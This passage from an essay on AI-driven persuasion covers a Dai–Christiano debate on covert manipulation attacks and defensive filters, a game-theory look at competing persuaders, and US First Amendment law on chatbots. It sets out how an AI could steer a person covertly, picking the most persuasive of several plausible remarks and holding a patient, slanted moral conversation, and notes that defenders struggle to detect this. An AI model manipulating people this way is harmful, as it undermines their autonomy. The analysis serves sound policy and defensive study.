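Honest senders would sometimes lose their deposits too. If an arbiter wrongly condemned one honest message in 1,000, honest senders would lose an average of 4p a message. If it wrongly condemned one in 50 messages from someone with an unpopular moral view, that person would lose an average of 80p a message.

Dai asked about an attack that would be much harder to notice. Someone tells their AI to talk with Christiano without raising suspicion, for years if necessary, until he adopts an ideology and spreads it to his friends. Each message would look like part of a normal conversation about ethics. Any error in them would be philosophical, and Dai doubts that Christiano's AI could spot it without first knowing which kinds of philosophical reasoning lead to true conclusions.

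Christiano answered with a simple version of the attack. The attacker's AI thinks of several things a person might plausibly say and sends whichever pushes the reader furthest towards the ideology. A defender couldn't identify the attack from one message, but would notice the pattern over a series of them. Suppose the effect of an honest remark on the reader averages zero, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the attacker always sends the most persuasive of five remarks, each one moves the reader about 1.16 × 2 ≈ 2.3 points towards the ideology on average, or 23 points after ten remarks. Ten honest remarks would typically move the reader about 2 × √10 ≈ 6 points in either direction.

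The calculation assumes the defender knows honest remarks would average zero. If the ideology has good arguments behind it, an honest friend might also move the reader 2.3 points each time. The defender sees only the message that arrived, not the ones the attacker rejected, so it may be unable to tell manipulation from a strong case. Christiano acknowledged this problem, but thought it could arise only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the reader and his AI don't, or when the AI has to defer to a discussion that includes those people.

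Dai's deeper worry was how the filters would affect honest people. One way to build a filter is to predict what an unmanipulated Dai would say and treat anything surprising as a sign of manipulation. But people sometimes change their minds in surprising ways. If Dai did, his AI might warn him that telling Christiano would increase his risk of being blocked, and he might keep quiet. Moral progress would then depend on what filters predicted people would think. Such a filter would also be hard to correct, because a person proposing a better filter would look like an attacker trying to weaken the old one.

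Christiano preferred to judge a message by its effects, without guessing whether the speaker had been compromised. He also hoped that people could put off hard moral questions until the most dangerous period had passed, and have their AIs not treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He wasn't confident that people would wait, since they might go on arguing online and tell their AIs not to interfere.

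Christiano's argument depends on a defender that is as capable as the attacker, knows as much and is loyal to the reader, and on some account of which reasons the reader would endorse. Ordinary people may not have such a defender, since a wealthy campaign could use a better model than a free assistant, and the company behind the assistant may itself be the manipulator. Dai's argument assumes that filters are common and treat unusual views as suspect, and that philosophical errors are much harder to detect than factual ones. The last assumption is plausible because philosophers agree on so little. Christiano's defenders therefore look promising against lies and threats, but much less so against a patient, slanted moral conversation. A filter that only added a note to such messages would do less damage than one that blocked them. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation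 to cope with, though not especially hard in principle.

### Competition between persuaders

Even a group that dislikes manipulation may feel it can't afford to stop. Suppose two churches have 1,000 members each, and a trained persuader could win over 5% of the other church's members every year. If only one church uses it, after ten years the other has

1,000 × 0.95^10 ≈ 599 members

If both sides use persuasive AI, their gains cancel out, and 2,000 people have been manipulated for a decade with no benefit to either side. Both would be better off if neither used it, but each does better by using it, whatever the other does.

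The churches could agree to stop, much as Christiano suggested that people might rule out some kinds of manipulation early on. Whether the agreement lasted would depend heavily on how quickly each church could catch the other cheating. Suppose a church gains 5 units a year by cheating until its rival finds out, and each church then loses 2 units a year in the open contest that follows. A church that cheats for one year gains 5 units, so it ends up worse off only if the contest lasts more than two and a half years. If the cheating stays hidden for ten years, the contest would have to last more than 25 years.

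Restraint is therefore most likely among a few large organisations that can inspect one another, such as the main parties in an election or the leading AI developers. It is least likely among thousands of online movements, because a new one can always start and ignore the agreement. The selection effect Barnes describes makes this worse, since the movements that refuse limits will tend to be the ones that grow. A law can help by fining whoever cheats, so that the others don't have to retaliate.

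Groups also differ in how much they would give up. The experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that a movement with the facts on its side could accept an accuracy rule and lose little, while one that relied on false claims would have strong reason to refuse. The rule would separate such movements less clearly on questions of value, because it would still let them present only the facts that favor their side.

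### What the First Amendment allows

Even when American regulators can reach a company, the First Amendment may also limit what they can do, because courts haven't settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had exchanged intimate messages with a companion bot for months. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* notes that the defendants compared their bots to characters in video games, which do have protection. In 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that stage, that the bot's output was speech, but she let the company invoke its users' right to receive that output. The parties settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

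Dobson Santiago (2026), in *The Listener's First Amendment*, argues that courts should consider the listener's rights instead of the machine's. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required Americans to request delivery of "communist political propaganda" from abroad. The law violated the recipients' rights, even though it was doubtful that the foreign governments sending the material had any. Another court later refused to hear a free-speech claim on behalf of Blackie the Talking Cat, but this left open whether a person who wanted to hear Blackie would have had a claim. If courts focused on listeners' rights, an American could challenge a law that blocked a foreign chatbot because of its views on religion.

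AI developers may also have free speech rights over how they train their models. Barthold (2026), in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, argues that choosing training data and alignment objectives is a form of editorial control, which the Supreme Court protected for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If courts accept this argument, a ban on training AI to change people's beliefs would restrict an editorial choice, which would make it more open to legal challenge than a rule about training first appears. However, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with the result in *Moody*, questioned whether content from algorithms that rely on language models reflects editorial judgement.

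Much also depends on what kind of rule a legislature writes. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three tests courts apply when the government makes a company publish something.

| Test | Where it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules about the content of speech | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, which it rarely can |
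| *Central Hudson* | Commercial speech | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commerce | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

Elon Musk's company xAI challenged AB 2013, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He thought the disclosures it requires were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models, so he applied the *Central Hudson* test. But he said xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" later. The company appealed, and in July the Knight Institute announced a brief in favour of transparency (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026), so not all free-speech advocates oppose such laws.

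Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgements. In 2024 an appeal court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation. A register showing who paid a chatbot company, and what instructions it gave its model, would be fairly easy to defend in court, while a duty to report how manipulative the model is would be hard to defend. A duty to publish how far a system shifts volunteers' views falls somewhere in between. The result is a number, but if the test were about abortion, the company could point out that the Supreme Court has called that topic anything but uncontroversial. Campaign chatbots are harder to regulate, because political speech isn't commercial. Even a rule that a party's bot must take the same position with every voter would probably face strict scrutiny.

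Rules about design may avoid some of these problems. Judge Conway let claims about the companion bot's design go ahead, and Dobson Santiago thinks courts can separate how a company built a system from the ideas it expresses, though he admits that the line is fragile. A bot built to hold a lonely teenager with manipulative messages is dangerous because of what it writes, unlike a lawnmower without a blade guard. A ban on threatening to withdraw affection could be described as either a design rule or a speech rule. Judges already disagree about similar cases. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which attacks the decision, a court in San Jose ruled in August that the First Amendment covers a platform's choice to block speech but not its choice to recommend it.

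Lawsuits over harmful AI answers raise the same issue and bear on Christiano's plan for liability. Tone (2026), in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, describes two mushroom hunters who needed liver transplants after trusting an encyclopedia. They sued the publisher and lost, because the court feared that liability would silence authors. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, expects AI developers to respond to such suits by blocking whole subjects, since they can't check every answer in advance. Deposits that readers choose to require from senders would pose less of this risk, because a sender who disliked the terms could send the message elsewhere.

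Courts may soon clarify what a company has to know before a state can punish it. Minnesota can fine a company up to $500,000 each time it lets a user access technology that makes fake nude images of people. The law imposes strict liability, so the state needn't prove intent or knowledge, and a federal appeal court is reviewing it, Kosseff (2026) explains in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), an earlier ruling went against Musk's company partly because it had waited almost three months to sue. If the appeal court requires knowledge, a state would find it much harder to fine a developer whose model had accidentally learned to manipulate people. Evidence that the developer had skipped obvious tests might not be enough.

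### Governments that police their critics

Free-speech groups fear what officials would do if chatbot output had no protection. EFF, a digital rights organisation, warns that the government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) similarly predicts that the government would have "almost limitless power" over what AI may tell people.

A law against deception can cover criticism even when its purpose is popular. In 2026 a judge issued an injunction against Montana's law on AI deepfakes over concerns that it discriminated by viewpoint. In *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, an article on the conservative site PJ Media, Manney (2026) objects that the legislature defined the offence to include criticism. The injunction shows that American courts can restrain such a law, but people in countries with weaker courts would have less protection.

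Powers against manipulation are especially easy to abuse, because critics of a government are trying to change people's beliefs, and often to make them angry. An opposition party's chatbot would fit many definitions of manipulation, and an official could investigate it in good faith while overlooking one that favours the government. The investigation alone could do damage, because a small organisation might spend months producing its training records, and people would hear that it was suspected of manipulating them.

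Some precautions would make it harder for ministers to use the law against their opponents. The law could cover the government's own chatbots, and require officials to prove a breach that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions, such as a missing entry in the register. It could also have a lottery choose which providers get a routine inspection each year, so that ministers couldn't choose them. A lottery would miss some offenders that a tip from an employee would have exposed, so regulators should also be able to act on complaints, but only after persuading a judge that the complaint concerns what the company did and not which side its chatbot took.
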